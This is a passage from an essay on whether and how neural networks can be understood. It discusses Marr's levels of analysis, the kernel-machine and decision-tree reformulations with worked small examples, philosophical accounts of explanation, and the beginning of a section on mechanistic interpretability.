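The analogy with chaos works better for training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a small image classifier at various points in its training, changed one copy slightly, and trained both on the same data in the same order. Changing a single weight at the very start was enough to produce two different networks, although both performed about equally well. To compare the two, the researchers tested networks with parameters between theirs, which performed much worse than either. The same small changes had a much weaker effect when made 0.5 per cent of the way through training.

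Even so, the distance between the copies did not grow exponentially, so the pendulum formula does not describe what they saw. Nobody needs to measure a network's starting weights either, because the computer has them exactly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports two training runs of Qwen3-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters, that produced identical curves. But repeating a run exactly still requires doing all the training, so it is no more a shortcut to predicting the result than running a finished network twice.

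### The algorithm between the task and the arithmetic

In June 2026, Alon Zakai, a software engineer at Google with a doctorate in neural computation, replied to Guest and colleagues on the kripken blog. Zakai, in *We Don't Understand Neural Networks at the Algorithmic Level*, uses a distinction made by David Marr, a scientist who studied the brain and vision. Marr thought that we can study any system that processes information at three levels:

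- The computational level is the task that the system carries out.
- The algorithmic level is the procedure it follows, including how it represents information along the way.
- The implementation level is the physical or low-level machinery that carries out the procedure.

Zakai agrees that we know what neural networks are for and what arithmetic they do. But we mostly don't know which algorithms they use, and Zakai thinks this is what scientists usually mean when they say they don't understand neural networks.

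Zakai illustrates this with an old-fashioned, hand-written chess program. Its task is to choose good moves, and its implementation is code running on a processor. Many algorithms could connect the two. The program might look up positions in a stored list, or it might work through the consequences of promising moves and score the results, giving, say, 3 points for a knight and 5 for a rook.

Now suppose you have bet money that you can beat the chess program. Knowing that it plays chess doesn't help you win, and neither does sitting at the computer that runs it. Knowing that it looks only three moves ahead would help a lot, because you could prepare a threat that takes four. If you knew that it relied entirely on memorised positions, you could play odd moves until you reached a position it hadn't memorised. Zakai points out that even if you had the source code, you would search it for facts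 like these.

Knowing that the chess program looks three moves ahead lets you predict which traps it will fall into before you run it. The comparison with the pendulum lacked this kind of shortcut. Engineers who train a neural network to play chess don't start with any such fact. They train it on positions and correct answers, but they don't specify whether it should memorise or calculate, or how far ahead it should look.

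Zakai answers the argument from logistic regression with statistical mechanics, the physics of large collections of particles. One billiard ball is easy to understand, and in a sense a billion of them only do the same thing a billion times. Physicists knew the rules for single particles long before they worked out many of the consequences for large collections, such as how the pressure of a gas depends on its temperature. Everyone agrees that they learned something by doing so, even though the rules stayed the same.

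That explains well what changes when there are thousands of units, but it doesn't show that researchers will find anything as simple as temperature in a neural network. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, think the same analogy fails for brains. The atoms in a gas are all alike, so swapping two of them changes nothing, and they quickly lose any trace of their past. Each cell in a brain may be unique, and its state can depend on things that happened soon after birth. The weights in a trained network are more like brain cells, since swapping two weights in the three-unit network could easily make it give wrong answers.

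Zakai's appeal to computer science is less convincing. Given the right weights, a large enough network that runs in a loop can carry out any procedure that a computer can. Zakai uses this against the claim by Guest and colleagues that networks, as "turbo-charged statistical models", can provide only correlations. The result does show that a network's arithmetic doesn't limit it to correlations, but it doesn't show which procedures training finds, as Zakai admits. A laptop can also run any of these procedures, and that is no reason to think we don't understand a laptop running a calculator.

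### What Guest and colleagues could reply

The easiest reply would be that an algorithm is a detail. We can understand databases without knowing how a particular one sorts its records, and physicists can understand pendulums without knowing where one will be in ten seconds. Zakai accepts that people can understand a system without knowing everything about it, and treats understanding as a matter of degree. If so, part of the dispute is about how much knowledge counts as understanding. But how much detail we need also depends on what we want to do. Zakai's other example is an app that counts carbohydrates and vitamins. A person with diabetes needs to know whether its figures come from a database that experts maintain and whether it allows for nutrients that block the absorption of others, because these details of the algorithm could affect their health.

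In another reply, Guest and colleagues accept that we don't understand one thing about a network, which is the data it stores in compressed form. They think a network holds data much as a database does. A librarian who knows how to search a catalogue understands the catalogue, even without having read the books. Likewise, if we don't know why a network gives a certain answer about clover, we may be ignorant about clover, or about what people have written about it, rather than about the network.

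Zakai answers that the same data can produce different networks. Larger networks often play chess better than smaller ones trained on the same games, so the games can't account for the difference. Compressing data also requires a method. Suppose a network judges chess positions only by counting the pieces, with 3 points for a knight and so on. It has compressed all its training games very crudely, by treating any two boards with the same pieces as equal. The same method determines how it judges positions it has never seen. People write a database's search language separately from its records, and they know how it works. Training a network produces its stored information and its method of using that information together, without anyone writing down either.

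This seems right, and it is a serious problem for the comparison with databases. The comparison works best for a network that has only memorised its training examples. But such a network would not generalise, and people build networks to use on new inputs.

The two sides disagree less about whether networks are mysterious than their titles suggest. Zakai sees no reason to think that the algorithms inside networks are an unsolvable puzzle, and rejects the inference from "we don't know how they work" to "they could be conscious". Guest and colleagues could accept everything Zakai says about chess programs and still fairly criticize people who make that inference.

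### A hundred lines of code and millions of weights

Lillicrap and Kording give reasons to agree with Guest and colleagues about a network's code and with Zakai about the trained network. They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. They have no doubt that they understand this code, and the students they teach it to come to understand it too. After training, the network has millions of weights. They can inspect all of these, but they know of nobody who feels that they grasp how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

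Lillicrap and Kording explain the difference by saying that people write the code, but most of the information in the weights comes from the world, which is complicated. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. People have long tried to write a short set of rules for unbeatable Go, but nobody has found one. Ordinary knowledge is even harder to reduce to rules. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and one in a famous song is red. These facts can't be worked out from a principle, so a system that uses them has to store them. It remains an open question whether the algorithm in a large network has a description short enough for a person to use.

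Knowing the code, the data and the training method still lets engineers do a lot. Lillicrap and Kording imagine giving a trained image classifier to someone who doesn't know how it learned. That person could use it for its original task and not much else. Someone who knows how it was built and trained can change the design, train it on a different task, or notice from the units' activity during training that learning has stalled. The two-parameter network's failure when *a* starts at −1 is a simple example of stalled learning.

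Knowing the design also supports some predictions about finished networks. Zakai notes that a transformer, the design behind most language models, can repeat a step only a limited number of times in a single run. We can infer from this, without examining its weights, that a model that has to answer immediately will fail at some long calculations, and that it may do better if it can write out intermediate steps and read them back. Such predictions resemble the claim that the pendulum's arms won't swing over the top. They are the best evidence for the view that knowing how a network works in general is a kind of understanding.

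People who call networks opaque sometimes overlook how much they know. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) describes the philosopher Humphreys's view that we know the general designs available for networks but cannot access more relevant details, including how the algorithm updates the network during training. If this means the rule for updating the weights, it is wrong for any network with public training code, since an engineer wrote the rule and anyone can read it. Humphreys is more persuasive about what the updates produce, because researchers often lack a method for working out what, if anything, a network's internal numbers represent.

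In most cases, knowing the recipe also isn't enough to predict what a particular trained network will do. Gyges, a blogger who writes about AI, points out in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* that no one can read the training code and work out what poem a chatbot will write about bees, or whether it will refuse to write one. Gyges adds that people usually reverse-engineer a machine because someone else built it and won't explain how, but researchers have to reverse-engineer neural networks that they built themselves.

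Knowing the intended function is not enough either. Engineers who wanted the two-parameter network to double every number would mispredict its output for −3 unless they checked the formula and the final parameters. Checking them is easy for a network this small. For a large one, Lillicrap and Kording suggest we would need an intermediate language, less detailed than the weights but more specific than the training code. A good one would let engineers write a strong Go player without training it. Lillicrap and Kording had no such language to offer in 2019, even though they could inspect every weight.

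## The view that rewriting a network as a simpler kind of model explains it

Some researchers think that older kinds of model already provide the intermediate language that Lillicrap and Kording wanted. If a network is really a decision tree, or a method for comparing new cases with old ones, then people who understand those models can apply that understanding to the network.

The boldest proposal of this sort concerns kernel machines, a widely used method that deep networks overtook in the 2010s. A kernel machine answers a query by comparing it with the training examples:

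*y*(*x*) = *b* + Σ<sub>i</sub> *a*<sub>i</sub> *K*(*x*, *x*<sub>i</sub>)

Here *x* is the query, *x*<sub>i</sub> is the *i*th training example, and Σ<sub>i</sub> sums over all the examples. The kernel *K* measures how similar two inputs are. The coefficient *a*<sub>i</sub> sets how much example *i* raises or lowers the answer, and *b* is a starting value.

Suppose a program values houses in thousands of pounds, starting from 200. Its training examples are a mansion with a coefficient of 100 and a cottage with a coefficient of −50. A house with a similarity of 0.6 to the mansion and 0.2 to the cottage is valued at 200 + 60 − 10 = 250. Anyone can see where the answer came from, and because people normally choose the kernel (the function that measures similarity) beforehand, they also know what counts as similar.

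Domingos (2020) argued in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* that gradient descent turns a network of any depth into a model of this form.

### From gradient descent to a sum over examples

The proof needs only calculus. Domingos imagines that the steps of gradient descent are infinitely small, so that the parameters follow a smooth path. Theorists call this gradient flow. If *L* is the loss and *w*<sub>j</sub> is parameter number *j*, then at each moment *t* the parameter changes at the rate

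d*w*<sub>j</sub>/d*t* = −∂*L*/∂*w*<sub>j</sub>

The right-hand side is how fast the loss would fall if that parameter alone rose.

Now take a query *x*, which need not be in the training data, and let *y* be the network's output for it. Training changes *y* only by changing the parameters, and the chain rule adds up the effects of all of them:

d*y*/d*t* = Σ<sub>j</sub> (∂*y*/∂*w*<sub>j</sub>)(d*w*<sub>j</sub>/d*t*) = −Σ<sub>j</sub> (∂*y*/∂*w*<sub>j</sub>)(∂*L*/∂*w*<sub>j</sub>)

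The loss is a sum over the training examples, and it depends on the parameters only through the network's outputs *y*<sub>i</sub> for those examples. Using the chain rule again gives

∂*L*/∂*w*<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> *L*′<sub>i</sub> (∂*y*<sub>i</sub>/∂*w*<sub>j</sub>)

where *L*′<sub>i</sub> is how fast the loss rises as the output *y*<sub>i</sub> rises. If the loss is half the squared error, *L*′<sub>i</sub> is simply the output minus the correct answer. Substituting this into the previous equation and adding over the parameters first gives

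d*y*/d*t* = −Σ<sub>i</sub> *L*′<sub>i</sub> *K*<sub>t</sub>(*x*, *x*<sub>i</sub>), where *K*<sub>t</sub>(*x*, *x*<sub>i</sub>) = Σ<sub>j</sub> (∂*y*/∂*w*<sub>j</sub>)(∂*y*<sub>i</sub>/∂*w*<sub>j</sub>)

The tangent kernel, *K*<sub>t</sub>, is large for two inputs when the same small changes to the parameters would raise the network's outputs for both, and zero when the changes that affect one output don't affect the other. So when training raises the output for one example, it also raises the outputs for inputs that are similar in this sense.

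Adding up all the changes from the start of training to the end gives the final output:

*y*(*x*) = *y*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) − Σ<sub>i</sub> ∫ *L*′<sub>i</sub> *K*<sub>t</sub>(*x*, *x*<sub>i</sub>) d*t*

Here *y*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) is the output of the untrained network. This is already a sum over training examples, but the errors and the similarities are still mixed together inside the integral. To separate them, Domingos defines the path kernel as the tangent kernel added up along the whole course of training, *K*<sub>path</sub> = ∫ *K*<sub>t</sub> d*t*, and then multiplies and divides each term by it:

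*y*(*x*) = *y*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) + Σ<sub>i</sub> *a*<sub>i</sub> *K*<sub>path</sub>(*x*, *x*<sub>i</sub>), where *a*<sub>i</sub> = −∫ *L*′<sub>i</sub> *K*<sub>t</sub>(*x*, *x*<sub>i</sub>) d*t* / *K*<sub>path</sub>(*x*, *x*<sub>i</sub>)

This looks like the formula for a kernel machine. The coefficient *a*<sub>i</sub> is an average of −*L*′<sub>i</sub> over training, weighted toward moments when the example was more similar to the query. The theorem's name includes "approximately" because real training steps are not infinitely small.

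### What Domingos concluded

Domingos argued that a deep network works like a kernel machine, which "simply memorizes the data" and compares queries with it, although people usually credit deep networks with discovering new ways to represent data. In his account, a network's weights are a superposition of the training examples, each stored as the gradient of the network's output for that example. He thought this helped explain why networks that generalise well often seem to replay whole training examples, and why their performance can fall quickly on inputs far from any of them.

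He also thought the theorem made networks much easier to interpret. Researchers often explain an output by looking for training examples that lie near the query, and the path kernel gives an exact meaning to "near". Inputs that are far apart in the ordinary sense, such as all the peaks of a sine wave, can be close together under the path kernel.

Domingos doubted that deep learning discovers representations. In his view, gradient descent only selects features from a fixed set, the gradients of a function that engineers chose before training.

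The theorem does not support all of this. It covers every model trained by gradient descent, including a straight line fitted to a thousand points. The line's prediction is a weighted sum over those points, but the line has only two adjustable numbers, and nobody could recover the points from them. If this counts as memorising, then a model can memorise its data and still have found a simple rule. A fitted line also gives correct answers far outside its training data if the true relationship is a line, so a kernel machine does not have to fail on unfamiliar inputs.

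The theorem also holds for a network trained on correct labels and for the same network trained on randomly shuffled labels. A large network can fit either set, but only training on the correct labels helps it predict the labels of new inputs. The explanation for this difference must lie in the details of the kernel and the errors, which the theorem does not specify.

### One training example and two predictions

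A small network shows how much depends on the kernel. It has two inputs, and its output is

*f* = *p* × *x*<sub>1</sub> + *q* × *x*<sub>2</sub>, with *p* = *u*² and *q* = *v*²

Training adjusts *u* and *v*. Both *p* and *q* start at 0.1, and the only training example is the input (1, 2) with the correct output 2.1. Gradient flow ends at *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.9, which fits the example exactly, since 0.3 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.1.

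The output changes at a rate of 2*ux*<sub>1</sub> as *u* rises and 2*vx*<sub>2</sub> as *v* rises. The tangent kernel of two inputs, *x* and *x*′, is therefore

*K*<sub>t</sub> = 4*p* × *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*′<sub>1</sub> + 4*q* × *x*<sub>2</sub>*x*′<sub>2</sub>

Suppose someone calculates this kernel before training and assumes that it will stay the same. At the start, 4*p* and 4*q* are both 0.4, so the training example's similarity to itself is 0.4 × (1 + 4) = 2. Training has to raise the output on that example from 0.3 to 2.1, an increase of 1.8, so its coefficient must be 1.8 / 2 = 0.9. The query (1, 0) has a similarity of 0.4 to the training example, so its predicted output is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46. For the query (0, 1), the similarity is 0.8 and the predicted output is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. These two outputs are the predicted values of *p* and *q*.

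These values also fit the training example exactly, since 0.46 + 2 × 0.82 = 2.1. But for the new input (1, 0), the frozen kernel gives 0.46, about 50% more than the trained network's 0.30, even though both are kernel methods that started from the same network and were trained on the same data.

The path kernel gives the right answer, 0.30, because it accounts for how the tangent kernel changed during training, when the similarity between (1, 0) and the training example rose from 0.4 to 1.2. But adding this up along the path requires knowing *p* at every moment, including its final value. For this query, the formula amounts to the statement that *p* ended at 0.30 because it started at 0.10 and training added 0.20, which is true but relies on the computation that the formula was supposed to explain.

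For networks of infinite width, the tangent kernel stays at its starting value, so theorists can calculate it in advance. Here it changes a lot, which also weakens the argument that networks don't learn representations. The similarity of (0, 1) to itself rose ninefold, from 0.4 to 3.6, while that of (1, 0) to itself only tripled. Training made the second input more important relative to the first, which is a very simple case of learning a representation.

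### Coefficients that depend on the query

In an ordinary kernel machine, each training example has one coefficient for all queries. In Domingos's formula, the coefficient depends on the query, because the query's similarities determine which moments of training count most in the average. He acknowledges this in a remark after the proof, but argues that the coefficients still play a similar role to those in ordinary kernel machines.

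Suppose the two-input network's loss is half the squared error and training stops slightly early, when the output for (1, 2) has reached 2. The single training example then has a coefficient of about 0.69 if the query is (1, 0) and about 0.58 if the query is (0, 1). The coefficients differ because *q* grows faster than *p*, so more of the similarity to (0, 1) comes late in training, when the remaining error is small. The example therefore has no single coefficient that works for all queries, unlike the examples in the house-price program.

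Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, call this dependence "difficult to interpret" and suggest stopping the proof one step earlier, before the multiplication and division, which leaves the integral of errors times similarities. They point out that the rate at which a network's output changes at any moment of training is exactly a kernel machine, even though the finished network is not quite one. They also replace the smooth path with the discrete steps of actual training and show that the formula then has an error that depends on the squares of the step sizes.

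Their experiments suggest the kernel is most helpful where people least need it. In one, a small network learned to separate 1,024 points in a plane, some on a circle and others well inside it. It classified every training point correctly and put its boundary about halfway between the two groups. The points most similar to a query under its tangent kernel were roughly the ones nearest the query in the plane, so a person could make sense of the kernel.

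In a harder task, the input was a row of 64 numbers with two ones and the rest zeros, and the network had to say whether the middle position lay between the ones. Courtois and colleagues checked all 2,016 such rows and found that the network was always right, though it had trained on only about half of them. Under its kernel, the rows most similar to a given row were those that shared exactly one of its two ones. But the researchers found it very hard to work out from the kernel how the network told the two classes apart. They concluded that the kernel becomes less informative as inputs get larger, and they did not manage to calculate it for a task with images.

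That task was to fill in a shape, given its outline. A simple procedure can do this perfectly by moving along each row of pixels and switching between "outside" and "inside" at every crossing of the outline. When a network trained on 10,000 images filled in new shapes of the same sort, its answers overlapped the correct ones by 99.8 per cent. On a much more complicated shape the overlap fell to 51 per cent, so the network had not learned the simple procedure. Courtois and colleagues take this to support the view that networks only interpolate between known examples.

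But another of their results is evidence against the idea that the similarity formula is what limits networks. They designed a network for a one-dimensional version of the task and trained it on rows with ten crossings. When it had at least eight channels (parallel sets of units), it learned the exact procedure and made almost no errors on rows with 20 crossings. With fewer channels it failed, although two were enough in principle. A slightly different design also failed. If the formula were the limit, it should have limited the successful network too. The theorem gave no reason to expect success with eight channels and failure with seven, and the researchers had to train the networks to find out.

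*An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) removed the assumption of infinitely small steps. In a real training step, the program calculates the gradients for the training examples once, at the starting parameters, and then moves the parameters in a straight line. Bell and colleagues therefore hold the training gradients fixed during the step, but average the query's gradient along the line. This gives an exact description of a trained network as a collection of kernel machines, one for each step.

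Merging these into a single kernel machine requires *L*′<sub>i</sub> to stay constant throughout training. It doesn't stay constant for the squared error in the two-input example. It does for classifiers with the standard loss, but only if we treat the last operation, which turns scores into logarithms of probabilities, as part of the network. If we treat that operation as part of the loss, the merger fails, although the computer does the same arithmetic. So whether a network counts as a kernel machine can depend on whether we assign an operation to the network or to the loss.

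Bell and colleagues tested the exact version on synthetic data and on images of handwritten digits. It reproduced the networks' outputs when they averaged the query's gradient over enough points in each training step. For the digits, using a single point per step, as earlier methods had, gave a poor match.

People generally choose kernels whose values shrink with distance, so that a model becomes less certain far from its training data. In the experiment with synthetic data, the learned kernel instead gave larger and more stable values further from the data in most directions. An example's weight also did not follow its ordinary distance from the query. Someone who assumed the usual behavior would therefore have expected the network to be uncertain in regions where it was confident. This is a serious problem for the claim that we understand networks because we understand kernel machines,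 since much of that understanding consists of rules of thumb that do not carry over.

Bell and colleagues used the same mathematics but reached nearly the opposite of Domingos's view of representations. They think their results support the idea that most of what a network learns is how to transform the data, after which only a trivial calculation remains.

### Tracing an output to its examples

The sum over examples is still useful for finding which training examples led a network to an output, rather than for predicting the output. Each example's term, −∫ *L*′<sub>i</sub> *K*<sub>t</sub>(*x*, *x*<sub>i</sub>) d*t*, is how much that example raised or lowered the output over the whole of training. Nobody can read this from the final weights, which combine the effects of all the examples. For the classifier trained on invented data, Bell and colleagues could list how much each point contributed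 to an answer. Some points near the boundary between classes contributed slightly more than others, apparently because the network still got them wrong late in training and so kept learning from them.

An example's contribution in this sense differs from the effect of removing the example and training again. Suppose the two-input network trains on two copies of the same example. Each copy contributes 0.1 to the final output for (1, 0), which is again 0.3. If we delete one copy and train again, the other contributes 0.2 and the output is still 0.3. To know what would have happened without a certain document in the training data, an investigator has to consider how its absence would have changed the effect of all the others.

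The exact method also takes a lot of storage, because it needs the network's parameters from every training step. At two bytes per parameter, one saved copy of a model with eight billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes, so a million steps would take up 16 million gigabytes. People who want to trace a large model's outputs this way have to use approximations.

### Trees and splines

The path kernel describes how training produced a network. Other reformulations describe only the finished network. For example, the two-parameter network that doubles positive numbers is the same as a decision tree that outputs twice the input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. The tree makes the network's failure on −3 obvious.

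*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) showed that the same rewriting works for any network whose units compute functions made of straight pieces, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each unit becomes a yes-or-no test, such as whether its weighted sum is positive. The results in one layer determine the tests in the next, and the results of all the tests determine a linear formula for the output. The tree gives exactly the same outputs as the network. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) later proved this formally for networks that use ReLU.

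Aytekin concluded that networks are "interpretable by design" and that the black-box idea is obsolete. His best evidence is a tiny network trained to square numbers. The equivalent decision tree had 16 leaves, or possible endings, and removing redundant branches reduced them to five. Each leaf holds a straight line, and the tree shows which inputs each line covers. A reader can see from the tree that the outermost lines continue straight while the true curve bends away from them, and can therefore predict that the network's errors will grow outside the range of its training data.

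But each extra unit can double the number of leaves. Jaakkola and Lee, in *Locally Constant Networks*, treat this as an advantage and show that *M* units are enough to represent a tree with 2<sup>*M*</sup> leaves. Such trees quickly become too large for a person to read, though. A first layer with 64 filters already produces at least 2<sup>64</sup> branches, or about 18 billion billion, and a program that printed a billion of them per second would need almost 600 years to finish. Most large networks have far more than 64 units.

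The tests in these trees are also hard to understand. A doctor's decision tree might test whether a patient is over 60, but a network's tree tests whether a weighted sum of all the inputs is above zero. When the inputs are the pixels of a photograph, such a test has no obvious meaning.

Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) consider the full decision tree for a network impractical to build, so their program in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* builds only the branches that the training examples use. The smaller tree agrees with the network on those examples but is least complete for unfamiliar inputs, where predictions would be most valuable. The program can add a branch when a new input needs one, but finding the right branch means working out how the network's units respond to that input, which takes most of the computation needed to run the network.

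Monke and colleagues admit that even these trees may be too complicated to understand, and use them to calculate how much each input feature mattered to an answer. Many people rely on methods such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate the importance of features without looking at the weights. Monke and colleagues found that these estimates differed from the figures calculated from the exact trees, and that the differences grew in more complex cases. On problems where the researchers already knew the correct explanation, only the tree-based figures matched it. They acknowledge that the comparison depends on what "importance" means. Still, people can use an exact tree to check approximate explanations, even if the tree is too complicated to read in full.

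The same facts about networks have another description, in terms of splines. A spline is a function made by joining simple pieces, such as the straight segments of a graph. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, proved that many common networks consist of layers of one particular sort of spline, which takes the largest of several linear functions. The unit that computes max(0, *u*) is the simplest case, with two. For the whole network, this means that

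output = *A*[*x*] × *x* + *B*[*x*]

where *A*[*x*] and *B*[*x*] are fixed numbers for all inputs in the same region. In the two-parameter network there are two regions. *A* is 2 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, and *B* is always 0.

A tree with 2<sup>64</sup> leaves has at least as many of these formulas, so the spline description does not make the network smaller. But it directs attention to the one formula that applies to a given input. If the network classifies photographs, *A*[*x*] contains a row of numbers for each class, with one number for every pixel, and Balestriero and Baraniuk read each row as a template. To choose between "cat" and "dog", the network multiplies the photograph by each class's template, adjusts for *B*, and picks the class with the higher score. The templates depend on the photograph, much as the coefficients in the path-kernel formula depend on the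 query. But they stay the same throughout a region, so someone who knows the templates for one photograph knows exactly how the network will respond to small changes within that region.

Classical theory about when templates work best led Balestriero and Baraniuk to add a term to the loss that penalised a network if its templates for different classes overlapped. This significantly improved classification on three standard sets of images and reduced overfitting, without any change to the networks' design. Better accuracy doesn't prove that the templates explain a network's mistakes, since many changes to training help for reasons nobody knows. But the experiment could have failed, and probably nobody would have tried it without thinking of networks in terms of templates.

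Other researchers have kept using the spline description. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) uses the regions to interpret what networks compute, and *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) draws on the theory.

### When a new description helps

The philosopher Josh Hunt argues that an exact reformulation can add to our understanding even though it has the same content as the original. In *Understanding & Equivalent Reformulations* (2020), he argues that people can differ in their understanding without having different explanations. *Symmetry and Reformulation* gives the example of Roman and Arabic numerals. XLVIII times XXV is the same multiplication as 48 times 25, but most people can do only the second on paper, and only in the second notation can we tell at a glance that the answer, 1,200, is divisible by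 100. Similarly, chemists can solve some problems in quantum chemistry either by a long elementary calculation or by a shorter argument from symmetry.

In *Epistemic Dependence & Understanding*, Hunt holds that a reformulation changes our understanding by clarifying a theory's epistemic structure, which is roughly what we need to know to work out something else. Hunt calls this view "conceptualism". The rival view, "explanationism", is that understanding can differ only where the explanations do.

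This is the best defence of reformulating networks, because it doesn't require the new version to contain any new facts. But it also gives us a way to criticise particular reformulations. We can work out a network's output from its final parameters and the input, whereas using the path kernel also requires the parameters at every step of training and all the training examples. By Hunt's measure, the path kernel is therefore worse for finding the output, but better for finding which examples were responsible for it, since we can't work that out from the final parameters alone.

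Michael Friedman gave a different defence in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* (1974), arguing that science helps us understand the world by reducing the number of independent facts we have to accept without explanation. Physicists once had separate laws for the pressure of a gas and for how fast it spreads. They then derived both from the laws of mechanics by treating gases as collections of moving molecules. Philip Kitcher later showed that Friedman's method of counting independent facts did not work, but many philosophers have found the basic idea attractive.

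Domingos applies his theorem to straight-line fits, deep networks and many statistical models, but it does little to unify them. Molecules, by contrast, explain why gases behave as they do under pressure, including how different gases differ. The theorem covers so many models because it assumes so little about each one. To learn why one network succeeds at filling in shapes and another fails, we still have to examine their kernels separately, so the number of facts we have to accept has hardly gone down.

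The physicist Richard Feynman valued equivalent theories because each one suggests different changes to a person trying to go beyond it. In his 1965 Nobel lecture, he said that such theories can agree in all their predictions and still differ psychologically. He spoke from experience. As a student, he had wanted to describe electrons as acting directly on each other, with no electric field between them. He and John Wheeler found a way of writing this that dealt with whole paths through space and time, whereas the usual approach followed a system from one moment to the next. The standard method for turning a theory into a quantum theory did not work on their version, so Feynman had to find another, which led him to a new formulation of quantum mechanics. Physicists still use that formulation, although the idea about electrons lost most of its appeal.

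On Feynman's account, a reformulation may seem unproductive for years and then turn out to be productive, so it would be rash to dismiss the path kernel for good. But this also means that proving a reformulation equivalent to the original is not enough to show that it is productive. The spline description and the decision tree describe the same regions and formulas, but the spline description has a better claim to being productive because it led to a new training method, while the tree mostly led to problems with size.

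The two-input network has a productive reformulation too. While it trains on the input (1, 2), *p* grows at a rate of 4*ep* and *q* at a rate of 8*eq*, where *e* is the remaining error. In percentage terms, *q* always grows twice as fast as *p*. So if *p* has grown by a factor of *s*, then *q* has grown by a factor of *s*², and on a graph with logarithmic scales the path of training is a straight line. Training ends when the output is correct:

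0.1*s* + 2 × 0.1*s*² = 2.1

The positive solution is *s* = 3, which gives *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.9. This method follows from the same equations as the path kernel and is just as exact, but it doesn't require knowing *p* and *q* at every moment of training. It also predicts the results of training runs that haven't happened. If the correct output were 1 instead of 2.1, *s* would be 2, and training would end at *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.4, which anyone can check by running it. But the shortcut depends on the simple form of this network, and nobody has found a comparable one for a language model.

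## The view that understanding means finding the parts that produce the behaviour

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability take one trained network and try to work out how its parts produce its behaviour, rather than looking for a formula that covers every network. They look for features, which are patterns of activity that stand for something, such as the colour green or the state of Texas. Features that act on one another to produce a behaviour form a circuit. To check what a part does, researchers intervene by switching it off (ablation), turning it up or swapping it for another, then run the network again and compare the outputs. Transluce's experiment with 9.9 and 9.11 was an intervention of this kind.

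*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets four conditions for an explanation of this kind. The explanation must concern the network itself rather than the software around it, refer to things that exist inside the network, trace a chain of causes from input to output, and make claims that a test could refute. A list of the questions that a chatbot tends to get wrong might be accurate and useful, but it would not meet these conditions because it leaves out the causes.

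They also distinguish between matching a network's outputs and matching its steps. A program that adds numbers column by column gives the same answers as any network that adds correctly, but it explains the network only if the network works column by column too.

### What would have happened otherwise

In a well-known account of explanation, *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward argues that an explanation shows how the outcome would have differed if something else had been different. The imagined change must be an intervention, meaning that it affects the outcome only through the thing being changed.

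This handles the barometer and flagpole cases, which Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions could not. Turning a barometer's needle by hand does not change the weather. Sawing a flagpole in half shortens its shadow, but the pole stays the same height when the sun climbs and shortens the shadow.

On Woodward's account, an explanation must let us predict what would happen if someone set a variable to a particular value, but not necessarily what will happen if nobody intervenes. In Scriven's example, a doctor could not have predicted that a patient with syphilis would develop paresis, but can say that treating the syphilis would have prevented it.

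Neural networks suit this approach better than patients do, since a researcher can set any number inside a network to any value and run it again. Even so, a single intervention can mislead. Suppose two units do the same job, and the network answers correctly as long as one of them is working. Switching off either one alone changes nothing, so a careless researcher would conclude that neither matters. The researcher would discover the mistake only by switching off both.

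Researchers have therefore adopted stricter tests for circuits, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe. A circuit *C* should perform like the whole network *M*, and it should go on doing so when parts are missing from both. If *F* measures performance and *K* is any set of parts in the circuit, then

|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

should be small. A circuit containing only A passes the first test, but removing A stops the circuit working and not the network, which still has B. Researchers also want a circuit to contain nothing unnecessary. These demands pull against each other, and programs that search for circuits usually find only approximate answers.

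### A network that adds by turning angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, explained one small network in unusual detail. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which means the count goes back to 0 when it reaches 113. For example, 70 + 60 is 130, so the correct output is 17. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums.

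The network soon got all the training sums right but got most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the others rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network turns each number into an angle. For a whole number *k*, called a frequency, the number *a* becomes an angle of

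*A* = *a* × *k* × 360° / 113

Increasing *a* by 113 adds *k* full turns, which leaves the direction unchanged, so the angles go back to the start exactly when the sums should. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines two of them using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*

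It then gives each possible answer *c*, with its own angle *C*, a score of

cos(*A* + *B* − *C*) = cos(*A* + *B*) cos *C* + sin(*A* + *B*) sin *C*

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens here only when *c* is the correct answer.

With *k* = 14, the number 70 becomes an angle of about 242.1 degrees and 60 becomes 156.1 degrees. The identities give

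cos(*A* + *B*) = (−0.468)(−0.914) − (−0.884)(0.405) = 0.786

sin(*A* + *B*) = (−0.884)(−0.914) + (−0.468)(0.405) = 0.619

These are the cosine and sine of 38.2 degrees, which is also the angle for 17. The score for 17 is therefore 0.786² + 0.619², or 1.

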